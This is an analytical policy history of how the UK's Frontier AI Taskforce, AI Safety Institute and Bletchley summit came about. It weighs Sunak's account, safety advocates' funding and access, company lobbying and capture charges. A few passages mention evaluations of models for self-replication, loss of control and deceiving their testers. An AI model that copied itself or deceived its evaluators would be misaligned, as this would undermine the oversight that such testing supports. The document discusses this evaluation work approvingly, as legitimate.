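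The Taskforce already existed when the Downing Street meeting took place, as the joint statement of 24 May confirms, so the same article oversimplifies by tracing AISI itself to that meeting. The meeting may well have changed the Taskforce's purpose, though. TIME reports that Sunak struck the deal on early access to models there. He announced it publicly on 12 June, while a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what it meant. That fits a decision that Sunak made quickly, near the top of government, leaving the details for later.

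According to TIME, insiders also argued for AISI on the grounds that democratic governments need the technical ability to examine advanced AI if they want any influence over decisions about it. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told the magazine that only governments had the legitimacy to make such decisions. A minister could accept this argument while thinking extinction very unlikely, so safety advocates and people with more ordinary concerns about corporate power could support the same institution. The reasons insiders give for AISI therefore do not show which group's support was needed.

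### How far to trust Sunak's memory

Sunak was speaking three years after the summit, when events seemed to have proved him right, and this may have affected how he remembered his earlier policy. Anthropic had just restricted the release of Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find flaws in software, and Smith suggested in the interview that it might be time to go back to Bletchley.

There are signs that he did. He described the summit's most important agreement as one to test models for risks in "cyber, bio, nuclear and other areas of national security interest". He left out loss of control, which AISI had planned to test for from the start. He also complained that some people had widened the safety agenda to include social questions, and said this was "not what we did in the UK". Yet AISI's first plans and the Bletchley Declaration both covered social harms. His memory of the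 summit's purpose has shifted towards the narrower security agenda of 2026, and his memory of its cause may have become simpler too.

In its June 2023 summit announcement, the government gave the meeting as only one of several reasons. City AM's *Sunak in DC* reports that in Washington, Sunak bristled at the suggestion that a medium-sized country could do little, and pointed to Britain's expertise. In a 12 June speech quoted by TIME, he attributed the warnings to "the very pioneers of AI", a phrase that would cover Geoffrey Hinton as well as the three executives. Governments tend to list every respectable reason for a decision, so the longer list is not necessarily more accurate, although it dates from within three weeks of the meeting.

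Another reason for caution is that Sunak now advises both Microsoft and Anthropic, and he presents Anthropic's head as having taken the trouble to warn an elected leader. He is open about the problem, and added "I would say this, wouldn't I?" when he praised Anthropic's willingness to talk to the White House about Mythos.

The appointments committee looked at the Anthropic role before he took it up. It noted that some of his policies could be seen as beneficial to a company like Anthropic, but it found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in expectation of the job, and concluded that nobody could reasonably see it as a reward. Anthropic had approached him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition, and he told the committee that he would give his fees to a charity he and his wife had founded. The committee barred him from lobbying the British government for the company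 until two years after he left office. These findings concern whether the appointment was proper, and even a proper appointment can affect how a person remembers events.

The letter also describes the 24 May meeting very differently. In the letter, it was a roundtable at which Sunak happened to meet Amodei among other business people, and his dealings with Anthropic were "limited". On the podcast eight months later, Sunak described it as the moment that led to the summit. The two descriptions are compatible, since one short meeting can change a person's mind. But Sunak had reason to play down his contact with Anthropic when he wanted the committee's approval for a job, and to play it up as a guest on a technology executive's podcast.

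However, Sunak's paid roles cannot fully explain why the executives are given a leading part. Ritchie and colleagues' version, in which the executives argued for a British-led summit, goes back to a 2024 article. Sunak had no post with Anthropic to protect then, as the committee did not clear that job until September 2025.

Ritchie and his co-authors wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which has an interest in finding that safety research moved the government. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* describes its research as "directly informing policymaking processes" in Britain, Europe and the United States. But Ritchie and his co-authors credit company heads with the origin of the summit and claim nothing for GovAI or its allies, which makes this part of their history more believable than if they had claimed credit.

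### Why leaders remember the last conversation

Even an honest and accurate memory of 24 May would probably leave out much of what caused the decision. Before a prime minister meets three chief executives, someone has usually decided that the meeting is worth his time, someone has chosen the guests, and officials have written a brief with the points to raise. He may have read a warning several times before he hears it in person. But he remembers the moment he became convinced, and the Cabinet Room is more memorable than a brief. In his account, Sunak dwells on the room, its green table and the decisions about war that earlier governments had made there.

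In a hypothetical case, a prime minister will act only if he thinks the chance of serious danger is at least 10%. Months of briefings and news raise his estimate from 1% to 8%, and a meeting with executives then raises it to 12%. He is right to call the meeting decisive, because he would not have acted without it. But he would not have acted without the briefings either, and they did more to change his mind. This pattern is common. Advice to ministers is also usually confidential, so leaders' anecdotes are unlikely to mention the people who did the earlier work.

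Sunak did not name any safety researcher, adviser or open letter in the interview, but that is only weak evidence that they played no part. It also does not show that an unnamed safety adviser wrote the brief. Sunak may have needed little preparation, since he said he had already thought about AI from his time working in California, and newspapers were widely reporting Hinton's warnings by May.

The choice of guests is a better clue than his silence. The three companies invited were those most closely associated with building ever more general systems, and their heads were unusually willing to talk about catastrophe. A government interested mainly in adoption and investment might have invited Microsoft, Amazon or a few British start-ups instead. Whoever chose the guests probably already thought that the most advanced models posed a distinct problem. This could have been a safety-minded adviser,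 an official who had followed the news, or one of the executives, since Sunak remembers them coming to see him with something to say.

The executives also had news that the advocates did not. Ministers had known the researchers' arguments since at least 2021 but had done little about them. Sunak says he was struck in 2023 when the people building the systems told him that progress was faster than they had expected. This suggests that a change in the technology, and in who was giving the warning, mattered more than advocates becoming more persuasive. The advocates' earlier work may still have determined how Sunak interpreted the news, since a prime minister could just as well respond to surprisingly fast progress in AI by building more data centres.

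The briefing papers that Sunak's staff gave him before the 24 May meeting would settle much of this. If they included a proposal for an international summit, TIME's sources were right about the planning, and the next question would be who wrote the proposal.

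## Which safety advocates held posts or had access

When Ian Hogarth became chair of the Taskforce in June 2023, its home department, DSIT, employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI, according to his first progress report that September (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). So most of the safety researchers whom critics later accused of capturing British policy had no post in DSIT when Sunak announced the summit. But some of their organisations had been advising officials for years, and by the autumn several were helping to design the Taskforce's tests.

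### Advice from outside

Academics founded CSER, the oldest of these organisations, at Cambridge in 2012. Its staff often moved on to policy work. Jess Whittlestone held senior research posts at CSER and a neighbouring Cambridge centre before she became head of AI policy at CLTR, and she is also an affiliate of GovAI, according to GovAI's short profile, *Jess Whittlestone*. One person could therefore have ties to all three of the British groups most likely to brief officials on extreme AI risk, so the same advice from all three was not necessarily three independent opinions.

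The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), founded in 2020, worked most directly with Whitehall. Much of its work is workshops, briefings and reports for the British government, according to its *Our Work*. In June 2021 it published *Future Proof*, a report on extreme risks, which some effective altruists later credited with the passage on AGI in the National AI Strategy three months later. The dates allow for this, but an official could also have got the idea from Bostrom's book. In 2022, CLTR gave evidence to a government review of computing power, published a set of AI policy proposals, and answered a parliamentary inquiry on AI governance on 28 November, two days before ChatGPT came out. In March 2023, ministers published a white paper that advised waiting.

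GovAI began in Oxford in 2016 and became independent of the university in 2021. Its *Annual Report 2023* claims that it offered "extensive advice to UK policymakers", including several memos, and lent staff to DSIT on secondment. GovAI also published a proposal for what the summit should achieve and spoke at the event. The annual report does not date the memos or secondments, so they may have come before or after ministers changed course.

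GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that policymakers had "quite abruptly, awakened" to what AI might do, and that most institutions were still unsure how to respond. By his account, GovAI was ready when governments sought advice. He doesn't claim that GovAI caused this change, even though he was writing partly for donors.

Donors from the safety community paid for much of this work. By June 2022, CLTR had received more than $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on long-term risks. GovAI drew on $4.2 million of donations in 2023. Its largest funder is Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism. This money kept a few specialists employed while ministers showed little interest in their subject.

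### The one researcher already in the department

Nitarshan Rajkumar was the only researcher Hogarth found in DSIT. Michelle Donelan had recruited him, and he put his PhD on hold to join in April 2023. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced many of the bold efforts" Britain was making on frontier AI safety. According to *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile of him as a visiting fellow, he co-founded AISI and co-created the summit and Britain's supercomputing programme.

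Because he arrived in April, he is the best-documented candidate for influence from inside the department, but these tributes give no details of what he proposed or when. He could have suggested a summit in May, or he could have spent that month on supercomputers and started on the summit after Sunak had decided to hold it. He may also have had less access to Downing Street in the weeks that mattered most, because Donelan had handed over to Chloe Smith by June.

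His start date is also uncertain. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* reports that when he left in the summer of 2024, he had advised the department and its predecessor for two years. He would then have started working for the government in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. If he was advising officials while they drafted the white paper, he might have influenced its sentence on existential risk, but no evidence connects him to it.

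It is also unclear whether he counts as a member of the safety community. According to his profile, he was an AI researcher from Mila, a large academic institute in Montreal, and had earlier worked as a software engineer at start-ups. The profile mentions no safety organisation before he entered government.

### Hogarth's essay

In April 2023, about two months before Hogarth became chair, the Financial Times published his essay warning that "God-like AI", his term for AGI, could be "a force beyond our control or understanding". According to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he urged companies to spend more on alignment research, cooperate with each other and accept some government oversight. A contributor who shared the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a post titled *FT*, thought Hogarth had got "a lot of things right", which sounds more like praise for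 a sympathetic outsider than for a colleague.

Sunak's staff almost certainly knew about the essay when they considered Hogarth for the job. If they had wanted the Taskforce only to promote British industry, they would have had good reason to choose someone else. This suggests that they appointed him at least partly because of his views on safety, or were comfortable with them.

### Recruits and partners after June

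Hogarth then hired quickly. By 7 September, his team included researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and others from the safety organisations Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. By the end of October he had tripled the team's capacity and had 11 partner organisations, according to his second progress report (Hogarth, 2023).

David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who works on alignment, helped the Taskforce plan its research before the summit. Yarin Gal, an Oxford specialist in machine learning, was its research director and kept his university post. In a ministerial statement in September 2023, the government said the researchers would work alongside civil servants under a senior DSIT official, so neither of them ran the organisation (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2023).

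Safety researchers were also a minority on the advisory board. Only two of its first seven members, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, were AI researchers, while three came from national security. Bengio had a larger role after the summit, when he chaired the international scientific report commissioned by the UK government. This gave him considerable say over how governments described the risks, although a panel of representatives from the participating countries advised him.

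The partners probably had more effect on the Taskforce's daily work than the board did. ARC Evals, part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for the ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help. It agreed to assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit. The Center for AI Safety helped the Taskforce reach other scientists. Other partners had different concerns. Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on cyberattacks, and the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined on secondment to design tests for social harms.

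Whittlestone was seconded to government part-time, which gave CLTR a closer view of policy than written submissions could. According to a TIME profile, she thinks many AI safety experts work in industry and are therefore vulnerable to conflicts of interest.

Two of the most senior technical recruits came later. Jade Leung, a co-founder of GovAI who had led OpenAI's governance work, joined in October 2023 and became AISI's chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving, who had led alignment research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined AISI after the summit and directed its research. In August 2025 Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister, made Leung his AI adviser. She would report to him and the technology secretary and divide her time between Downing Street and AISI, according to Data Centre Review's *Former OpenAI executive Jade Leung named as Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). By then a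 founder of a safety organisation plainly had access to the prime minister, but her appointment came almost two years after the Bletchley summit and so cannot explain it.

### What journalists found about the money

In a September 2023 Politico article, *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*, Laurie Clarke raised the question of the safety community's influence on the government. Critics soon took it up, including the AI Now Institute, which cites the article in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* when arguing that concern about existential risk has often drawn attention away from harms AI companies already cause.

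The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, published its own investigation shortly before the summit. It claimed that the Taskforce was "riddled with conflicts of interest" and that the influence of big technology companies and effective altruism explained the summit's agenda. A version appeared as Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). Together, the two versions list these payments:

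| Recipient | Connection to the Taskforce | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | Helped to plan its research | Open Philanthropy | $1.25 million in two grants |
| David Krueger | | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $880,000 |
| David Krueger | | Long-Term Future Fund | $200,000 |
| David Krueger | | EA Foundation Fund | $10,000 |
| Mila | Bengio was its scientific director | Open Philanthropy | $2.4 million |
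| Mila | | Google | $10 million in three grants, 2016–2022 |
| OpenAI | Christiano worked there until 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $30 million in 2017 |
| Ought, a non-profit | Christiano sat on its board | FTX's charitable fund | $5 million in 2022 |

The Citizens also reported that the Alignment Research Center had received "extensive funding" from bodies linked to effective altruism, but gave no figure. Open Philanthropy had funded Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety too, so safety donors had supported several organisations that supplied the Taskforce with staff or expertise.

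These connections are real, and some deserved more scrutiny than they got. For example, Christiano was advising Open Philanthropy when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, his employer at the time. But that was an American grant, made six years before the British decision. Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" about $2.3 million. That wording could mislead readers, because research grants usually pay for students, staff and computing.

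Google gave Mila about four times as much as Open Philanthropy did, so if funding is a sign of influence, Google had more influence over Bengio than the safety community did. The Citizens blames both and would accept this, but Google's larger share makes the payments less useful for explaining why Britain chose to focus on frontier risk. The investigation gives no evidence that a donor asked for a summit or a testing body, or that an official acted on such a request.

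DSIT did not respond when The Citizens asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI and how the department's conflict-of-interest rules would work in practice. Clifford later answered the related charge that the government was neglecting present harms. He told a committee of MPs that the summit had covered bias, discrimination, misinformation and electoral interference, and that he saw them all as "dimensions of safety" (UK Parliament). He did not explain in that answer how the government had chosen its advisers.

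### The people who came by other routes

Several of the people with the most authority over the summit and AISI had no background in the safety community. Clifford was an investor and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government funder of high-risk science. His closest known tie to an AI company was that two of Google DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had invested in his firm, Entrepreneur First.

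Before joining the Cabinet Office's board in 2020, Henry de Zoete was a special adviser at the Department for Education, worked for Vote Leave (the official Brexit campaign) and founded Look After My Bills, which finds households cheaper energy. He later became Sunak's adviser on AI and, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, led the government's approach to AI, including the Bletchley summit and the creation of AISI.

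Career officials filled many of the other posts. Ollie Ilott, the Taskforce's director, came from the prime minister's private office and had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. Another official, Oliver Jones, worked on the Bletchley summit as a private secretary in Downing Street (*Oliver Jones*, OECD website profile). AISI's later leaders have had similar backgrounds. Adam Beaumont, formerly head of AI at GCHQ, followed Ilott as interim director (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). In August 2026 de Zoete became director and Nate Burnikell, who had spent a decade in various government departments, became chief strategy officer (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026).

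People from politics, business and the civil service mostly ran the organisation, while safety researchers were more prominent among its technical staff. The safety community could still have influenced the leaders through its essays, but their careers give no reason to assume that it put them in their posts.

Later careers can also mislead about how someone entered government. De Zoete and Rajkumar both took fellowships at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative after leaving government, but de Zoete, at least, had come to Whitehall from politics and business, not through a network of AI governance researchers.

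### Would someone else have acted differently?

How much a person's access mattered depends on who would otherwise have held the post and what they would have done. If the likely replacement would have made the same choices, the access made little difference, however senior the post.

Rajkumar may have been hard to replace, since DSIT had no other frontier AI researcher. The department might have found another specialist through the general scheme for exchanging experts that it launched that same month, as techUK's *The UK Science and Technology Framework* records. But many machine-learning researchers in 2023 thought that talk of extinction was premature, and one of them might have advised ministers to concentrate on computing power. Without any specialist, officials would have depended more on the companies for technical advice. Since there is no record of what Rajkumar recommended before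 June, nobody can say whether different advice would have changed the decision.

If Hogarth had turned the job down, Sunak would probably have appointed another technology investor or executive, who would have inherited the same budget, promise of access to models and instruction to prioritise safety research. But another chair might have hired consultants, or left recruitment to the civil service and had very few researchers by November. Hogarth knew the field, and his public concern about AI risk probably made it easier to recruit people who shared it. He probably made a large difference to how quickly the Taskforce moved and whom it hired, but little or none to Sunak's decision to hold a summit, which came before the appointment.

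Krueger's effect was probably small, because he helped for a short time and another alignment researcher could have given similar advice. The same is probably true of Whittlestone, unless she took part in a decision during her secondment that has not become public. Bengio would have been harder to replace, because few scientists had his standing and a chair who dismissed catastrophic risk would have overseen a very different report. However, he was already among the most cited researchers in the field and might have reached his views without help from safety organisations.

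Leung and Irving joined too late to affect the decision to found a safety body, but they could affect what it studied. A research director with a cybersecurity background, for example, might have concentrated on hacking and done much less research on whether future systems would stay under human control.

The case that the community influenced AISI is therefore stronger for its staffing and research than for its founding. Ministers did not need alignment researchers to see that a government should be able to examine powerful technology, and they already had a funded taskforce. But in the summer of 2023 very few people outside the AI companies had tested a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and many who had done so worked for organisations like ARC Evals. Without them, the Taskforce would have struggled to prepare any tests of autonomous replication by November.

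Much seems to have depended on recruitment. The AI Safety Institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. Now called the AI Security Institute, it has more than 100, from companies, universities and non-profits. Not all of them are safety advocates, and good pay, computing power and access to unreleased models would have attracted some people whatever their views. But in its first few months the Taskforce could offer little beyond a mission and a deadline, which probably appealed most to people who already thought the problem was urgent.

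Without those recruits, the government could have turned to GCHQ, the universities and the AI companies. GCHQ had the skills to test whether a model could help hackers, and government scientists could have worked on the risk from biological weapons. A body built this way would probably have studied misuse seriously, but it would have had less reason to study loss of control and fewer staff qualified to do so.

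## What companies and advocates asked for, and what each got

In the summer of 2023, safety organisations and people at AI companies published lists of what they wanted Britain to do with the Taskforce and the coming summit. If ministers met one side's requests and refused the other's, that would be some evidence of whom they had listened to.

That a group got what it asked for is, by itself, weak evidence that it influenced the government. Groups tend to ask for what they think they can get, so a lobbyist who predicts the government's decisions well can look successful without changing them. Disagreements between advocates and companies are better evidence, because ministers could not give both sides what they wanted.

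Most of the lists date from between July and September, after Sunak had announced the summit and given the Taskforce its new priority. They can help show who influenced the details of AISI and the summit, but not who caused the frontier-risk turn. The two open letters from the spring came early enough, but neither asked for a summit. The extinction statement made no specific request. Ritchie and colleagues note that the pause letter also called for new regulatory authorities, strict certification and liability rules.

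### The advocates' lists

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) was a letter to Sunak and Donelan, dated 10 September. The institute wanted licences for large training runs, compulsory audits by independent third parties before release, and a ban on releasing systems that failed. It also urged Britain to bring forward its own AI legislation, because it thought voluntary guidelines and sector-by-sector rules could not manage risks to society as a whole.

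Other requests were easier to grant. The institute asked ministers to invite China, to collect safety plans from the companies before the summit and to share the plans with other governments. It proposed a second summit in May 2024 and further summits every six months. It also suggested a session on harms that simple algorithms had already caused, such as the Dutch childcare benefit scandal.

*Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce*, published by the British AI safety company Conjecture on 21 July 2023, went further. It proposed two limits on the computation used to train a model. Above the lower limit, companies would face close monitoring, reporting duties and regular audits. Above the higher one, the government would ban training by default, but might relax the ban if companies could show how they would predict and control the results.

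Conjecture also doubted the kind of testing that the Taskforce was preparing to do. Testers prompt a model and see how it responds, so they learn only about the abilities that their prompts happen to bring out, and a clean result cannot show that a dangerous ability is absent. Conjecture therefore wanted the government to be able to stop a training run partway through. A finished model can be stolen, or used inside the company, even if the government has banned its release.

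### What people at the companies wanted

The companies made few public requests of the British government and talked to ministers largely in private, so it is harder to establish what they wanted. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the fullest list of requests on 5 July 2023 in *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*, which ranked the Taskforce's possible jobs by priority. He warned that the list might not match his company's views.

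His top priority was the ability to query the most advanced models directly, so that officials could check companies' claims and examine new models before release. His second was testing for misuse and alignment, including whether a model deceives its testers. He ranked research on social effects and a report by experts every six months lower. His staffing plan adds up to 15 to 20 people. He thought access through an ordinary software interface would be enough for about 90% of the work, so companies would seldom need to hand over a model's weights, the numbers set during training.

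Four months later, ministers published a similar programme in AISI's founding paper. But by the time Clark wrote, companies had already promised the Taskforce early access and Hogarth was recruiting, so Clark may have been describing the government's plans as much as influencing them. He also thanked Jess Whittlestone of CLTR for feedback, so the list was not purely a company's.

### The paper that both sides wrote

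In early July, researchers from safety organisations, universities and AI companies published a proposal for regulating the most powerful models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had 24 authors, about a third of whom had ties to companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Others came from GovAI, CLTR and CSER. Individual authors did not necessarily endorse every claim, and they did not speak for their employers.

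They gave three reasons for treating these models differently. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, companies struggle to prevent misuse of a model after release, and models can spread quickly through theft, leaks or open release. They argued that a government that regulates only the uses of AI would therefore act too late. This contradicted the March white paper, in which ministers had chosen to regulate uses rather than the technology.

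Anderljung and colleagues wanted safety standards, a duty on developers to report to regulators, and a means of enforcement. They thought self-regulation was "unlikely to provide sufficient protection". They were more cautious about licensing, which they considered justified only for the riskiest activities, and only when there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches seemed inadequate. Licences for the models of 2023 might have been an excessive burden. They also warned that companies could capture a regulator that lacked expertise, and that regulation could strengthen already dominant companies.

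CLTR presented the paper at No 10, according to one of its own memos from August 2023, seen by journalists. Sunak's special advisers on AI and senior DSIT officials attended. This is the best-documented case of safety researchers putting a written proposal in front of the prime minister's staff. The presentation came too late to explain the decision to hold a summit, but it may have been early enough to affect the summit's focus.

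In September, DSIT renamed the Taskforce and the government said that the summit would focus on frontier AI. The minister explained the new name with the phrase "public safety and global security", which also appears in the definition of frontier AI in the paper's introduction, at least in the November 2023 edition. That edition was a revision, so the phrase could have come from the minister.

If the presentation influenced ministers, they adopted a softer version of its description of the problem and left out its remedy. Anderljung and colleagues defined a frontier model as one that could have dangerous abilities. The summit organisers defined it as a general-purpose model at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day, according to *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, a 2023 post from the research group Convergence Analysis.

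### Seven demands and their results

| Demand | Independent advocates | Frontier companies or their staff | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause | A six-month halt, or a default ban above a size limit | Opposed, though one chief executive would consider it later | No pause |
| Licensing of frontier models | Licences for large training runs | Some staff supported it for the riskiest future systems | No licensing |
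| Binding rules | New laws, compulsory audits and an enforcement agency | Some staff thought self-regulation would not be enough | No new law |
| Government testing capacity | Wanted, with power to stop unsafe systems | Wanted by a co-founder of Anthropic | AISI, without powers over companies |
| Voluntary pre-deployment access | A first step towards compulsory access | Promised in June | Promised again in November, with few details |
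| Published company safety policies | Safety plans before the summit, or a public questionnaire | Some staff supported disclosure, voluntary or compulsory | Leading companies published policies before the summit |
| A regular scientific report | Monthly or more frequent government bulletins | An expert summary every six months | An international report chaired by Yoshua Bengio |

Ministers refused the three demands that would have restricted the companies by law, and granted some version of the other four. Those four imposed no legal duties and had supporters among both the companies and the advocates.

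Companies and advocates disagreed most clearly about whether to pause AI development. On 30 May, the Future of Life Institute (2023) complained that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". In November, campaigners demonstrated outside Bletchley Park to demand a pause. At a press conference there, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of the start-up Inflection AI, said he saw no evidence that models the size of GPT-4 posed catastrophic risks, but thought the industry might have to consider a pause within about five years (Perrigo, 2023, *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*).

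However, ministers had decided against early legislation in March, before Sunak met the three chief executives, so the companies' success here does not show that they persuaded ministers. A government that disliked new rules would have rejected a pause even if every company had said nothing.

The demand for binding rules is more revealing, because some company staff agreed with the advocates. Sam Altman of OpenAI also told the US Congress that regulation was "essential", according to the AI Now Institute. Ministers still passed no law. Either they had their own reasons for not legislating, or the companies wanted regulation less in private than they said in public. The AI Now Institute says that within fifteen months Altman was lobbying against what it calls a minor safety provision. This supports the explanation that OpenAI was less keen in private, but American lobbying in 2024 is weak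 evidence of what companies told Sunak in 2023.

Advocates did better with specific requests that were easy to meet. Before the summit, the Future of Life Institute had asked for companies' safety plans, and Conjecture had proposed a voluntary questionnaire with the answers published online. The government then listed 42 safety practices and asked leading companies how they were applying them. The companies, including Meta, replied publicly. The government's request resembles the advocates' proposals closely enough to suggest influence, but officials could easily have thought of it themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI were also adopting their own safety frameworks that year.

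The summit programme also matched much of what advocates had asked for. Its discussions of misuse, loss of control and effects on society were close to the sessions the Future of Life Institute had proposed. The second summit took place in May 2024, the month the institute had suggested. But the government had published its five aims for the first summit before the institute wrote its letter. The Convergence Analysis post expressed regret that the government's plans did not mention existential risk, so at least some people in the community felt they got less than they wanted.

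Groups with access to government still did not get their larger demands accepted. Hogarth had invested in Conjecture, and its chief executive, Connor Leahy, attended the summit. In an interview with Perrigo, Leahy praised Britain for doing "something really phenomenal", although ministers had adopted none of Conjecture's proposed limits on training. The Future of Life Institute (2024) later called itself a "key civil society participant" in the summit. Yet in its *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023), published two days before the summit began, the institute was still complaining that AI had no meaningful binding safety standards. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI Policy Proposals* (2023), published in November, listed a pause and licensing first.

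### A promise of access without a power to enforce it

Sunak announced in November that companies would let governments test new models before release, but it was unclear what he had gained. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already promised Britain "early or priority access" in June, and Perrigo noted that Sunak did not explain how the new agreement differed. Sunak also did not say whether governments would get the models' weights or only query the models through an interface.

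The June promise was not easy to put into practice. At the end of October, Hogarth wrote in his second progress report that the Taskforce was still working with the companies to secure access. In April 2024, journalists reported that most of the leading companies had yet to let AISI test their newest models before release.

Clark gave a more favourable account that year, which Ritchie and colleagues quote. He said that when it was time to test, Anthropic gave AISI access and the institute's staff were "just instantly running large-scale tests". The two accounts may describe different months or different companies. But AISI had no legal right to see a model, so whether and when it saw one depended on each company's goodwill.

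Voluntary testing had commercial advantages for the companies over licensing. A company cannot sell a product that is refused a licence, but it can still release one that does badly in voluntary tests. Government testers also offered expertise that the companies lacked, since, as Clark observed, they could check a model's answers against classified information. Companies could also cite the testing when customers or politicians asked about safety. A company with no concern about catastrophe could have made the same promise for these reasons alone.

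### Labour's promise of binding rules

Sunak's ministers left open the option of legislating later. At the summit, Sunak said binding requirements would probably be necessary but that now was the time to move quickly without laws, according to Newswav (2023). The law firm Cooley's briefing *Beyond the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) notes that the King's Speech five days later contained no AI bill, despite pressure from a Commons committee. In February 2024, the government predicted that all countries would eventually want "targeted mandatory interventions" on the most capable systems, but still proposed none for Britain.

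Labour promised to go further. Peter Kyle, then its technology spokesman, mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" after Bletchley. The party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the new government's first King's Speech mentioned "appropriate legislation" for the same purpose. Ritchie and colleagues point out that ministers did not fully commit to a bill in that session of Parliament.

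For a time, DSIT was drafting a frontier AI bill. The Tony Blair Institute, citing media reports, described a plan to make the companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding and to put AISI at arm's length from ministers. This would have been close to what the advocates wanted, though less than a licensing system. But in January 2025 Keir Starmer promised to "test AI long before we regulate". ControlAI, a campaign group, noted in a briefing that Kyle had promised to make the commitments mandatory and that they were still voluntary. In October 2026, under Andy Burnham, there is still no frontier AI bill, and the government's AI policy update of 7 September lists none.

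Ritchie and colleagues suggest Labour feared losing foreign investment, particularly from America. Kyle said ministers needed "humility" and "statecraft" in dealing with companies that outspent the British state on innovation. In *Code Dependency* (2025), Shearer and Davies call Labour's early language on AI "bullish and deferential" and worry that the party's approach will reinforce technology monopolies.

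Three prime ministers from two parties have therefore left frontier developers without binding rules of this kind, although one of those parties campaigned on introducing them. Sunak's personal views are thus a poor explanation for why the advocates' main demand failed. A better explanation is that all three governments wanted investment and growth. This does not settle whether the voluntary arrangements made legislation easier to postpone.

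### Did the companies' concern come from the safety community?

Some of the influence attributed to companies may have come indirectly from the safety community. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whose money has supported CSER and CLTR, was an early investor in DeepMind. Investors with ties to effective altruism put hundreds of millions of dollars into Anthropic. People also moved between the safety community and the companies, as Jade Leung did. Allan Dafoe, another GovAI founder, became head of long-term governance at DeepMind while still chairing GovAI's advisory board.

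On this view, three chief executives who talked to a prime minister about existential threats were repeating ideas that the community had spent a decade developing and funding. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, accepts a similar link but criticises the activists for it, because he thinks they have "only accelerated AI development".

The argument is probably right about where the ideas came from. But the companies' leaders would probably have raised these risks in 2023 without any help from advocates that year, because by January they already held these views and employed people who shared them.

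The origin of a company's ideas is also a poor guide to whether it will act on them when doing so is expensive. Meta, which had no comparable roots in the safety community, published a safety policy before Bletchley, as Anthropic did. If the community's influence on the companies mattered for British policy, the clearest evidence would be a company supporting an expensive measure that its competitors opposed. None of the results in 2023 required a company to do that.

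### Two charges of regulatory capture

In 2023, critics accused the companies of regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gains control over the rules or officials meant to restrain it. But the critics disagreed about what the companies were trying to get.

Some critics suspected that the leading firms wanted regulation that would keep out competitors. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told Perrigo that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation", and feared rules that would further entrench the industry's interests. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported a similar worry in America, where critics thought that technology donors were using AI safety to protect the leading firms from competition. The economist Robin Hanson said in the article that many effective altruists thought it safer to have a few closely watched companies, and so were not eager to reduce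 concentration in the industry.

If the leading companies had captured British policy for this purpose, we would expect licences or restrictions on openly released models, which would have hurt smaller rivals most. The Future of Life Institute had asked for both, but Britain introduced neither. Whittlestone told Perrigo that the summit had not left enough room to find more agreement on open models. The absence of these rules counts against this version of the charge, though companies might still have hoped for them later.

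Andrea Miotti, then Conjecture's head of strategy and governance, who had written its list of priorities, made a different accusation in September 2023. He said effective altruists and AI companies had become so intermingled that this part of the community was "very subservient to the AI companies", and called it a "real regulatory capture story". Miotti believed the danger was real and wanted much tougher rules. He complained that the people with access to government were asking for too little.

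Michael Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, rejected the idea that the movement served the companies. He said that people inspired by effective altruism had warned about AI before the current companies existed, and that many of Open Philanthropy's grantees supported strong regulation over industry objections. Two years later, responding to critics in the Trump administration, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy said in Fortune (2025) that its work was nonpartisan and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks. That reply is about whether the risks are real and does not answer Miotti's point.

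The public record partly supports Levine. In February 2024, CLTR warned of "considerable risks to moving too slowly" on regulation. In 2025 Ritchie and colleagues at GovAI, which had Open Philanthropy funding, recommended a regulator for the most advanced AI development. Organisations that simply served the industry would have had little reason to say these things publicly.

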